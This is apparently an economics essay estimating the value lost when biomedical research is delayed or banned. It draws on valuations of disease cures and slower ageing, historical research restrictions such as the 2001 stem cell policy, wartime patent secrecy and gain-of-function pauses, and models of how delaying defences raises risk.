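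Published life tables give results similar to the formula's. According to the US government's tables for 1989–91, about 22 per cent of newborns would eventually die of cancer, and eliminating it would add about three years to life expectancy, compared with 2.6 years under the formula. About 47 per cent would die of major cardiovascular disease, and eliminating that would add nearly seven years, compared with 6.6 under the formula.

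These calculations assume that people saved from one disease are no more likely than anyone else to die of another. In their working paper, Murphy and Topel suggest that people saved from heart disease may be more likely than others to die of cancer later. This could partly explain why the overall cancer death rate stayed fairly constant while deaths from heart disease fell. If the same people are vulnerable to several diseases, each cure adds even less.

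### Why one cure makes the next more valuable

Competing risks also mean that cures are worth more together than separately. Suppose heart disease, cancer and dementia each caused a quarter of deaths at every age. Curing heart disease would add 3.0 years to life expectancy. Cancer would then cause a third of deaths, so curing it would add another 4.2 years. Dementia would then cause half of deaths, and curing it would add another 7.2 years.

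Murphy and Topel find the same pattern in their dollar values. They value a 10 per cent fall in all death rates at $18.5 trillion, of which $3.3 trillion, or 18 per cent, exists only because death rates fell between 1970 and 2000. Those earlier falls left more people alive to benefit from further progress, and made each of them more likely to reach the ages at which the remaining diseases strike. The share is 23 per cent for a fall in deaths from stroke, which mostly kills older people, but only 8 per cent for a fall in deaths from road accidents.

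An analyst who values each cure separately and adds up the results will underestimate the loss from a policy that stops research on several diseases at once.

### The value of slower ageing

A treatment that slowed ageing would reduce the risk of many diseases at once. On the curve above, cutting the death rate at every age by 9 per cent would add one year to life expectancy, and so would slowing ageing by about 1.5 per cent.

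Scott and colleagues estimated the value of slower ageing. They based their model on Murphy and Topel's, with an average value of a statistical life of $11.5 million, and multiplied each person's age by a factor δ to get a biological age. At present δ is 1. If it fell to 0.9, a 70-year-old would have the health and death rate of today's 63-year-olds.

They compared slower ageing with two other improvements and named all three after characters in fiction. Swift's Struldbruggs live longer but keep getting frailer. Wilde's Dorian Gray stays healthy but doesn't live longer. Peter Pan, who never grows up, stands for slower ageing, which improves both health and survival. The table shows what people of different ages would pay.

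| Improvement | Age 20 | Age 40 | Age 60 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more year of life, with health declining as now | $141,500 | $199,400 | $257,700 | $288,100 |
| One more healthy year, without a longer life | $328,500 | $429,700 | $536,900 | $653,800 |
| Slower ageing that adds one year of life | $262,600 | $333,900 | $378,500 | $380,200 |

Each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, but the value falls more slowly if ageing slows. For a 40-year-old, the tenth extra year is worth 25 per cent less than the first if health declines as it does now, but only 14 per cent less if ageing slows, because people want more years when they expect to be healthy in them.

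Slowing ageing enough to add one year of life expectancy in the United States would be worth $37.6 trillion, about four-fifths of it to people already alive in 2017. Adding ten years would be worth $366.8 trillion. These sums measure what people would pay for better health and longer life, not forecasts of income. In a16z's *economic case for curbing aging*, Scott explains that the gain from one extra year equals about $700 billion a year, or just over 3 per cent of American GDP. *International Gains to Achieving Healthy Longevity* (2023) puts the yearly gain at about 4 to 5 per cent of GDP across a range of countries.

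Scott and colleagues also compared slower ageing with cures for single diseases. They used a study of 41,204 older men with diabetes, which linked the diabetes drug metformin to lower rates of other diseases. They assume that after five years of treatment, new cases of cancer and heart disease fall to about a third of their usual number and new cases of dementia to about half. Starting treatment at 75 would then add 2.9 years to life expectancy at birth. The benefit would often match or exceed that of eradicating cancer, dementia or heart disease.

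Those are very large effects to expect from one pill. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the drug's effects still need to be confirmed in large trials and may be smaller for women, younger people and people without diabetes. If it worked a tenth as well in people without diabetes, its value to them would be about a tenth as large.

### Pensions and health costs

Longer lives also cost governments money. *Substantial Health And Economic Returns From Delayed Aging* (Goldman, Cutler and colleagues, 2013) estimated these costs with a simulation of Americans over 50 that predicts each person's illnesses, medical spending and work two years at a time.

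The study compared three scenarios of medical progress, each phased in between 2010 and 2030. New cancer cases fell by 25 per cent in the first, and new heart disease cases fell by 25 per cent in the second. In the third, delayed ageing, the risks of death, disability and most major chronic diseases fell by 1.25 per cent for every year lived past 50, reaching 25 per cent at age 70.

| Scenario | Life expectancy at 51, in 2030 | Extra people over 65 in 2060 |
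|---|---|---|
| No special progress | 35.8 more years | – |
| Less heart disease | 36.6 | 2.0% |
| Less cancer | 36.9 | 0.8% |
| Delayed ageing | 38.0 | 6.9% |

Delayed ageing would also increase the number of older people without disabilities by 15 per cent. Goldman and colleagues estimate its benefits at $7.1 trillion over fifty years, valuing each QALY at $100,000. But the comparison partly reflects the size of the changes they chose. The model treats all three scenarios as free, and nobody knows whether delaying ageing by this much would be harder or easier than preventing a quarter of cancers.

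If ageing were delayed, Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, would spend less per older person each year. But there would be so many more older people that government spending on health care and income support would be about $420 billion higher in 2060. One of the researchers told the Alliance for Aging Research, which administered an award that helped fund the study, that delayed ageing would not pay for itself through lower health spending.

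About 70 per cent of the $420 billion is for health care, which uses up doctors' and nurses' time. The rest mostly moves money from taxpayers to retired people, which is not a loss to society in the same way. But higher taxes discourage work, and the USC Schaeffer Center's *Technical Appendix* (2026) puts that damage at 67 cents per dollar raised. At that rate, raising the whole $420 billion through taxes would do about $280 billion of damage, which together with the extra health care brings the cost in 2060 to about $575 billion. The benefit would still be larger, because delayed ageing would keep about 7.3 million more older people alive in that year. That is worth up to $730 billion at $100,000 each, before counting better health for everybody else.

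Governments could avoid most of the tax increase by raising the age at which people qualify for benefits. In the simulation, raising it gradually from 65 to 68 for Medicare and from 67 to 68 for Social Security, the public pension, more than covers the extra spending.

### Why the estimates differ by a factor of ten

Goldman and colleagues value 2.2 extra years of life at $7.1 trillion, while Scott and colleagues value two extra years at $75 trillion. Most of the difference comes from whom the studies count and how they value the extra years. When Scott's team counted only people over 50 and adjusted for Goldman's discount rate and value of life, their figure fell to $21 trillion. They attribute the remaining threefold gap to timing, since their treatment works for everybody at once and Goldman's arrives over twenty years.

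More recent estimates focus on GDP. Raiany Romanni-Klein interviewed 102 scientists for Silver Linings, an online simulation described in AFAR's *Scholar-in-Residence Raiany Romanni-Klein, PhD, launches interactive Silverlinings.bio tool*. According to the newsletter Fitt Insider (2026), slowing ageing by one year would add $408 billion a year to American GDP and save 1.72 million lives by 2050. AFAR funds research on ageing, so it has an interest in high figures. Users can change the simulation's results by entering their own dates for each breakthrough.

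Any gain in GDP depends on whether healthier people work for longer. The USC Schaeffer Center's *The Economic Value of Americans Working One More Year* estimates that each year Americans delay retirement is worth about $1 trillion. It optimistically assumes that all 3.8 million people who would have retired keep working and produce as much as the average full-time worker. There is some evidence that people respond to longer lives by working more. Scott and Piot (2025) report in *The Longevity Dividend* that workers over 50 account for 90 per cent of Europe's increase in employment over the past decade.

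### From the value of a cure to the cost of delay

For a delay of a few years, the expected loss is roughly

chance of success × value of one year with the treatment × years of delay

A treatment that slows ageing enough to add one year of life is worth about $700 billion for each year it is available, and a treatment that adds ten years is worth about $7.2 trillion a year. Murphy and Topel value a cure for cancer at $50 trillion, which implies $1.75 trillion a year at their discount rate of 3.5 per cent. A cruder method gives a similar answer. About 550,000 Americans died of cancer in 2000, and valuing each death at $2 million, the value of remaining life at 70, gives $1.1 trillion.

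The table gives the expected loss from a three-year delay, measured at the time when the treatment would have arrived.

| Chance of success | Slower ageing, one extra year | Cancer cure | Slower ageing, ten extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.05 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $10.8 trillion |
| 10% | $210 billion | $525 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| 1% | $21 billion | $53 billion | $216 billion |
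| 0.1% | $2.1 billion | $5.3 billion | $22 billion |

The chance of success changes the loss in this table by a factor of 500, far more than the disagreement between Scott's and Goldman's teams does. It is also the number economists know least about, and neither team tried to estimate it.

The trade association BIO found that drug programmes entering human trials between 2011 and 2020 had a 7.9 per cent chance of winning American approval. If ten drugs against ageing each had an 8 per cent chance and their results were independent, there would be a 57 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. But they might all fail for the same reason, for instance because mice age differently from people, and then ten drugs would be little more likely to produce a success than one. A drug could also win approval without slowing ageing by a useful amount.

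### Has anything slowed human ageing?

No treatment has yet been shown to slow ageing in people. Researchers have made mice and other animals live longer by changing their genes, diet or hormones. The drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice even when treatment starts late in life.

The human evidence is much weaker. In an American trial of people at high risk of diabetes, those given metformin died at almost the same rate over about 21 years as those given a placebo, though some of the placebo group later took the drug. In PEARL, a trial published in 2025, healthy adults took low doses of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug did not reduce fat around the organs, the main outcome, although women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. The trial was far too short to measure any effect on lifespan. According to AFAR, the first clinical trial with ageing itself as the outcome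 is still a future project.

Gains in life expectancy have also slowed where people live longest. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) studied eight of the longest-lived countries, along with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that life expectancy rose by an average of only six and a half years between 1990 and 2019. They think it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men will reach 100 this century unless medicine can slow ageing. One reason is that most of the easy gains have already been made. Saving a newborn adds nearly eighty years of life, while saving an 80-year-old adds about eight.

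This is strong evidence against large gains from curing diseases one at a time, but much weaker evidence against large gains from slowing ageing, which nobody has yet achieved. Olshansky is one of Goldman's co-authors, and *Is Life Extension Today a Faustian Bargain?* argues that delaying ageing could be the most efficient prevention available this century.

### Forecasts that AI will speed up biology

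Some people expect artificial intelligence to make such treatments much more likely. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

Amodei argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing, and that the same few scientists often make several of them. He thinks this suggests that talent is scarce and that millions of capable AI systems could make such discoveries ten times as often. He also thinks scientists could have made many of them earlier. They knew about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, for about 25 years before they used it to edit genes.

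If he is right, a ban that prevented this acceleration would cost far more than a three-year delay. A treatment that would take 5 years with AI would take 50 without it, a delay of 45 years. Multiplying the annual loss by 45 would overstate the total because discounting compounds, but at 2 per cent a year the delay would still destroy 59 per cent of the treatment's value. For slower ageing that adds one year of life, with a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected loss is about $2.2 trillion, compared with $210 billion for the three-year delay.

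Amodei also suggests that lifespans could double to about 150 years, because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. The comparison is poor because rich countries cannot repeat the large fall in childhood deaths. On Scott and colleagues' curve, death rates at every age would have to fall to about a thousandth of their present level for life expectancy to reach 150 without slower ageing. Halving the rate of ageing would raise life expectancy to about 143 years, so the prediction depends almost entirely on whether ageing can be slowed that much.

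Trials and approval take about seven years, which may also limit the speed of progress, however quickly AI finds new drugs. Amodei replies that trials are often slow because most drugs have small effects, which take many patients and a long time to detect. He adds that regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year. But researchers could count infections in those trials within months, whereas a drug against ageing might take many years to show an effect on deaths.

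*Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* proposes a faster way to test anti-aging drugs. Healthy middle-aged adults would take one of three candidate drugs for a year, and researchers would check whether their blood chemistry changed as it does in mice given drugs that lengthen their lives. A drug that passed would go on to a longer trial. The test could help researchers choose between candidates, but they would still have to show that people with those blood changes live longer.

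## What happened when research was restricted in the past?

Past restrictions provide firmer evidence of the value lost to a ban than forecasts do, because economists can count what scientists published or patented before and after a rule took effect. Forecasts depend on guesses about discoveries nobody has made.

### How to measure the effect

A rule that restricts research in a field may have done harm even if output grew afterwards. For example, if American laboratories published 100 papers the year before the rule and 120 a few years later, while foreign laboratories went from 100 to 200, American output was only 60 per cent of what it would have been at the foreign rate of growth.

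But the United States may be losing ground in science generally. To allow for this, researchers look at a similar field that no rule restricted. If American papers there rose from 100 to 160 while foreign papers doubled, American output would have slipped to 80 per cent of the foreign level anyway. The effect of the rule is then

(120 ÷ 200) ÷ (160 ÷ 200) = 0.75

or a fall of 25 per cent. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It works only if the two fields would otherwise have developed in the same way, and if the rule did not affect the comparison field.

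Comparing American output with foreign output can also overstate the loss when a rule drives research abroad. Suppose American and foreign laboratories would each have published 100 papers without the rule, and the rule moves 20 papers abroad. American laboratories then publish 80 and foreign ones 120. American output is now a third below foreign output, although the United States has lost only a fifth of its papers and the world has lost none.

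### Stem cell funding after 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining these cells destroys the embryo. Federal money could pay only for research on cell lines that already existed, and mouse cells had contaminated most of those. Private and state funders could still pay for work on new lines.

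Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted later papers that cited 16 important early papers on stem cells. They compared this field with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields grew rapidly after American breakthroughs in 1998, and laboratories could not easily switch from one to the other. The table shows how far American papers on stem cells fell behind foreign ones, after adjusting for the corresponding gap in RNA interference.

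| Years | American shortfall |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

The August decision cannot explain much of the 2001 shortfall, because a project takes at least six months to reach print. Furman and colleagues attribute the shortfall to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election. The new administration had also put pending grant proposals on hold. If Furman and colleagues are right, the prospect of a restriction did almost as much damage as the restriction itself.

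By 2007 the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance, but a recovery in yearly output does not replace the missing papers. If every year counts equally, the shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 add up to nearly three years of American output.

Rich universities recovered fastest. Output at the top 25 American universities fell to about 33 per cent below the expected level on average, but had almost returned to that level soon after 2003. Output at other American universities was 46 per cent below the expected level and recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Researchers who also held federal grants had to keep their federally funded work in a separate laboratory, which not every university could afford.

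Some scientists found partners in countries with looser rules. American papers with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but showed no effect after that, while papers by Americans alone fell much further.

*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an article in The Scientist, argues that the policy increased funding by prompting states, companies and charities to step in. But they were slow to act. New Jersey, the first state to award grants, did not do so until December 2005, when the recovery had already begun. The fall in papers also suggests that the new money did not make up for the restriction in the early years.

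The loss to science as a whole was probably smaller than the table suggests. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison field instead, American work on human embryonic cells fell clearly behind only in 2002 and 2003. One explanation is that the policy also affected this comparison field, because scientists who gave up on embryonic cells could easily move to adult or animal ones.

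The study counts papers, and nobody knows how many patients would have benefited from the missing ones. Counting citations to older work also misses entirely new approaches. Starting in 2006, for instance, Japanese scientists found ways to turn ordinary body cells into cells much like embryonic ones, which made embryos unnecessary for some purposes.

### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

A government can also allow research but stop anyone from using the results. During the Second World War the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, most often in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the orders together when the war ended. In ordinary times the office issues only tens to hundreds of these orders a year, as the economist Daniel Gross explains on VoxEU.

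Gross found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that firms which received these orders moved their patenting into other kinds of technology. They were still doing so in 1960, fifteen years after the orders had ended. These firms may have expected to lose control of their inventions again. Some may also have kept inventing in the same fields without applying for patents, in which case the fall in patents overstates the fall in invention.

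Secrecy orders also held back people who had never received one. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, an earlier version of Gross's study, found that fewer inventions built on the secret ones, that those inventions came later, and that fewer people patented for the first time. An application from 1940 could stay secret for about five years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for months at most. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), later patents cited the secret inventions of 1945 about 15 per cent more often than those of 1940. That gap alone is weak evidence, since the inventions of 1945 may have been more useful in peacetime.

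The secrecy orders seem to have achieved their purpose, because the technology stayed out of public view, but that secrecy also damaged later invention.

### The break between scientists after 1914

The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries, and a boycott kept German and Austrian scientists out of many international meetings for years afterwards. No government had banned any line of research, so the case shows what happens when scientists keep their laboratories but lose access to other people's results.

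In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on the best research from their own country. World War I disrupted both groups, but only the first lost its main source of ideas. After 1914, that group published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less of the work that led to Nobel Prize nominations. It also introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents, which suggests that the loss extended to industry.

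Schwarz and his co-authors also found that productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as among those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. Later work therefore seems to depend heavily on a small number of excellent papers. If so, counting the projects that a ban stops could underestimate its harm when those projects are outstanding.

The comparison would be misleading if the war affected the two groups differently in other ways. German chemists, for example, relied heavily on German research and also did a lot of war work. Comparing many fields and countries reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

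### Security rules for dangerous pathogens

After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress restricted who could handle the most dangerous pathogens and made laboratories register and secure them. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws. The comparison was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the laws did not restrict.

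Discover reported that scientists published more papers in the field and that the laws did not appear to deter newcomers. But authors left anthrax and Ebola research more quickly than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

The research also became much more expensive. In The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said that every $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and 3 afterwards. Across the whole study, the cost per paper rose two- to fivefold, according to CMU Portugal, a partnership that includes the researchers' university.

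This increase is hard to attribute to the laws, because federal funding for biodefence also rose steeply after the attacks. If a field's funding rises tenfold and its output only doubles, the cost per paper rises fivefold even without new rules. Some of the money went on secure laboratories that would take years to produce results. The case shows that a field can grow under heavy regulation if the government spends enough, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the loss caused by the regulation itself.

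### Pauses on risky experiments

Scientists themselves began the best-known pause. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They were particularly worried about experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and about those that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The pause lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions.

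Nobody seems to have measured how much value was lost because of this pause. The loss was probably small, since the pause was short and didn't affect most of molecular biology. The company Genentech produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. Even if the pause delayed everything that followed by the full seven months, the insulin would have been approved in early 1982 at the earliest without it.

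The safety rules that followed probably caused more difficulty. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took a team to a military laboratory in England because American rules required stricter containment for work with the human insulin gene than Harvard could provide. The experiment failed because of contamination. Genentech avoided the problem by building the gene from chemicals, a method the rules did not cover. The NIH now plans to replace those rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft published in August, would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

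In October 2014 the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments (those that give a pathogen new abilities) on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause at first affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let 10 of them continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced case-by-case review. Apparently no one has estimated how much knowledge was lost, and with so few projects it would be hard to do so.

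President Trump ordered a broader pause in May 2025. It suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended projects study antibodies and do not directly involve a pathogen.

A permanent policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed on 20 July 2026. It ends federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work could seriously harm society, for example by making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. A single independent body will review borderline projects, ideally within 90 days. The 2025 suspension continues until that body exists and each agency has written its own guidance. The published policy gives agencies 180 days to do this,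 or until mid-January 2027, although Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* reports a limit of 120 days.

The policy does not ban privately funded research, which would require a new law from Congress, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, thinks it will frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general. It is too early to test either view, because most papers from work that would have started in 2025 or 2026 would not have appeared yet.

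### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice containing beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version of the rice in 2000, but no country let farmers grow it commercially until the Philippines did in 2021.

Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that delaying Golden Rice led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. Approving a new crop is hard to reverse, so a government unsure about its effects may reasonably wait for more information, even if the expected benefits are somewhat larger than the costs. They calculated that the Indian government must have expected the rice to impose costs of at least $199 million a year for waiting to be justified, and they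 treated this figure as a measure of the opponents' influence.

The $199 million is therefore not an observed loss. It also rests on the assumption that India could have approved a finished crop and chose not to. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover (2016) argue that the rice was not ready. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. The institute developing it reported in 2014 that its test plants yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. If the 1.4 million years of life are spread evenly over the decade, the estimate falls by 140,000 years of life for each year in which farmers could not have grown the rice anyway.

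Supporters reply that opposition and regulation were among the reasons golden rice took so long. Ingo Potrykus, one of its inventors, blamed strict rules for years of delay, and protesters destroyed a test field in the Philippines in 2013. Both sides may be partly right, and nobody has worked out how much of the delay each cause explains. Meanwhile, vitamin capsules and better diets reduced deficiency, so the rice could save fewer children. In 2024 a Philippine court revoked the permit to grow it.

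### Where the work went

Few scientists seem to have emigrated because of these restrictions. American stem cell researchers mostly stayed where they were and found foreign partners or private donors. In Furman and colleagues' statistical model, stem cell research outside the United States shows no clear rise compared with research on RNA interference, which counts against a large move abroad. Gilbert's team went to England for one experiment. The firms that Gross studied switched to other technologies rather than moving abroad.

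How well research recovered depended on what the restriction had damaged. American stem cell research returned close to its expected level in about six years because scientists found other funding, even though the policy stayed in force until 2009. The patent office lifted its secrecy orders in 1945, but the affected firms had formed a habit of avoiding those technologies and were still doing so fifteen years later.

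None of these studies directly compares the harm to restricted work with the harm to later work that would have built on it. The evidence from patent secrecy only partly supports the view that later work suffers more. Other inventors built less on the secret inventions, but the secrecy orders also made the inventions themselves harder to sell and led the firms that owned them to patent in other fields. The harm to later work may also look larger because researchers can easily count citations to earlier papers or patents but can hardly count experiments that nobody did. Furman and colleagues, for instance, did not estimate how many new cell lines scientists would have created.

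### Worldwide bans and narrow ones

An enforced worldwide ban would probably do more damage than these studies measured. Bush's policy left American scientists free to use private money, work with foreigners and read foreign papers. A worldwide ban on embryonic stem cell research would have removed all three options. The 46 per cent drop at universities outside the top tier gives some idea of the effect when alternative funding is scarce, but even those universities could still use the older cell lines with federal money.

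Comparing American output with foreign output understates the harm if foreign scientists also made slower progress because they had fewer American discoveries to build on. A worldwide ban would leave no unaffected country for comparison, so economists would have to compare fields instead. Those comparisons fail if the banned research would have helped the other fields too. The evidence from 1914 suggests that such losses can be large.

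The same studies could easily overestimate the value lost to a narrow ban. Human embryonic stem cells were an unusually exciting field in 2001, and the average restricted project is likely to matter less. Scientists who leave a banned topic also do useful work elsewhere, but a study of that topic alone leaves that work out. And people are more likely to study restrictions that seem to have done harm. Nobody has estimated the value lost to the narrow, short pause of 1974, while researchers have studied the much broader break of 1914 in detail.

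## What protection is lost when defensive technology is slowed too?

Some of the research that a ban delays would have protected people from disasters. Defensive technology, such as vaccines and disease surveillance, prevents, detects or limits harm. If it arrives late, people face the danger for longer.

Suppose a disaster strikes at an average rate of h per year until a defence arrives that stops it completely. The chance of getting through D years safely is exp(−hD), so delaying the defence by D years adds a risk of

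1 − exp(−hD)

| Danger per year | 3-year delay | 10-year delay | 50-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 39% |

If the defence would remove only half of the danger, h in the formula should include only that half. If the defence never arrives, the disaster eventually becomes almost certain.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports forecasts that can supply a value for h. They come from a tournament with 170 participants, half experts and half superforecasters, people with a good record in short-term forecasting. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that, by 2050, a non-engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 1.7 per cent. Together with their forecasts for 2030, these answers imply yearly risks of about 0.2 and 0.06 per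 cent in the 2030s and 2040s. A ten-year delay to a perfect defence would then add a risk of such a pandemic of 2 per cent on the experts' figures or 0.6 per cent on the superforecasters'. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, so the expected loss is at least 1.6 million or 480,000 lives respectively.

Natural dangers to humanity's survival are far smaller. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the annual chance of human extinction from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000. Delaying every defence against such events by fifty years would therefore add a risk of less than 1 in 17,000. The need for faster defences against extinction depends mainly on dangers people have created, such as nuclear weapons.

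### Waiting and taking a step

A pandemic can start in any year, so the total risk grows the longer people wait. Other dangers arise only when somebody acts, such as by running an experiment that might release a new virus. Postponing that experiment for ten years lowers the total risk only if researchers make it safer in the meantime or end up never running it.

The same research can risk one disaster and protect against another. Suppose an experiment has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and otherwise produces a defence against an equally bad natural disaster, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year. If a government bans the experiment for good, people avoid the 1 per cent risk but have no defence against the natural disaster. The chance that it happens is about 1 per cent over ten years and nearly 5 per cent over fifty.

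### Can regulators separate harmful work from useful work?

A regime could avoid delaying defences if it stopped only the dangerous work. In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) saw no way to hold back only the harmful inventions, even though he argued that new technology had become more dangerous. Countries had once expanded into new territory to absorb the tensions that technology created, but he thought the world was running out of room.

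Von Neumann wrote, in a passage that Clancy quotes, that nobody could "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought useful and harmful technologies were so intertwined that only stopping all progress would hold back the harmful ones in the long run. He wrote that attempts to keep military science apart from open science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time, and he expected any division into useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten. LawSnap's *Can We Survive Technology* also quotes his claim that the more useful a technique is, the more instability it can cause. If so, a regulator who bans the most dangerous research will often ban some of the most valuable.

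Supporters of differential technology development reply that regulators need not separate the two kinds of work for ever. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues suggest in *Differential technology development* that this principle could guide research funding and regulation. The working-paper version gives low-emission energy as an existing example, because governments have favoured it over more harmful alternatives. The idea may be very old. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of how to defend cities to make attacking them impractical.

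An invented example shows how much the order of arrival can matter. Without any policy, a dangerous technique arrives in ten years and the defence against it in twenty. Between those dates, the risk is 1 per cent a year.

| Policy | Technique arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of disaster before the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 9.5% |
| Pause all research now for 5 years | Year 15 | Year 25 | 9.5% |
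| Pause all research for 5 years after the technique arrives | Year 10 | Year 25 | 13.9% |
| Halve the speed of all research | Year 20 | Year 40 | 18.1% |
| Delay only the technique by 5 years | Year 15 | Year 20 | 4.9% |
| Bring only the defence forward by 5 years | Year 10 | Year 15 | 4.9% |

Even the five years of separation that von Neumann thought possible would roughly halve the risk in this example. Clancy also thinks several years of differential development could be quite valuable.

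The approach fails when the defence depends on the dangerous work. For example, virologists may need to grow a pathogen to test a vaccine against it. If delaying the technique by five years also delays the defence by five years, the risk returns to 9.5 per cent. Speeding up the defence avoids this problem if researchers can develop it without the technique, and doesn't require a regulator to ban anything.

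### Pandemic vaccines

Covid-19 provides the best measurements of what a defence is worth. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of the epidemic to recorded deaths in 185 countries, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in the year after 8 December 2020. Many countries undercounted Covid-19 deaths, so the true number prevented was probably higher.

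The first covid-19 vaccinations outside trials came about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments and vaccine funders have since adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. In 2024 Barnsley and other researchers estimated that meeting this goal for covid-19 would have prevented about 8 million more deaths. If a similar pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of starting each year, a five-year delay in reaching the goal adds a 9.5 per cent chance that one starts before the goal is met. The expected loss from the delay is about 760,000 lives.

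Starting vaccination a few weeks earlier in an outbreak can save many lives. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* modelled vaccination in Rio de Janeiro and estimated that starting ten days earlier and vaccinating about 25 per cent faster would have prevented about 15,000 deaths, and starting thirty days earlier about 32,000. If both figures assume the faster pace, each of the extra twenty days would have prevented an average of more than 800 deaths, although Rio reported 189 deaths on the day vaccination began. An early dose can prevent a chain of later infections as well as one person's illness.

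Developing covid-19 vaccines quickly depended on decades of research that had other aims. Several of the vaccines used messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins and which scientists had identified in 1961. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of its building blocks stopped it from provoking a harmful immune reaction. Other researchers developed fatty particles to carry it into cells. By 2017, work on MERS, a related virus, had shown how to keep that virus's spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine.

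A regulator in the 1990s could hardly have known that this research would help against a pandemic in 2020. But without it the world would not have lost all 14.4 million lives, because other vaccines made with older methods became available at about the same time.

### Growing out of danger

Some economists argue that faster growth in general makes humanity safer. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, suggested that we may be living in a "time of perils", when technology has made mass destruction easier but defences have not yet caught up. Faster growth could shorten this period.

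In the later version with Philip Trammell, the simplest model makes the yearly danger depend only on how advanced technology is. The total danger is then the sum, over all levels of technology, of

danger per year at that level × years spent at that level

and the chance that humanity survives is exp(−total). Faster growth means fewer years at each level, so it lowers the total, even if danger rises at first. If technology stops advancing at a dangerous level, the total grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

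This model doesn't explain why danger should ever fall. A second model adds a government that can give up some consumption for safety, and the yearly danger becomes

δ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the most people could consume, x is the share they actually consume, and δ is a constant. The exponent α shows how strongly new technology raises the danger, and β shows how strongly giving up consumption reduces it. In a poor society extra consumption is worth a lot, so people accept the danger. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and their lives are worth more to them, so they give up more consumption for safety. The danger first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists have described for pollution.

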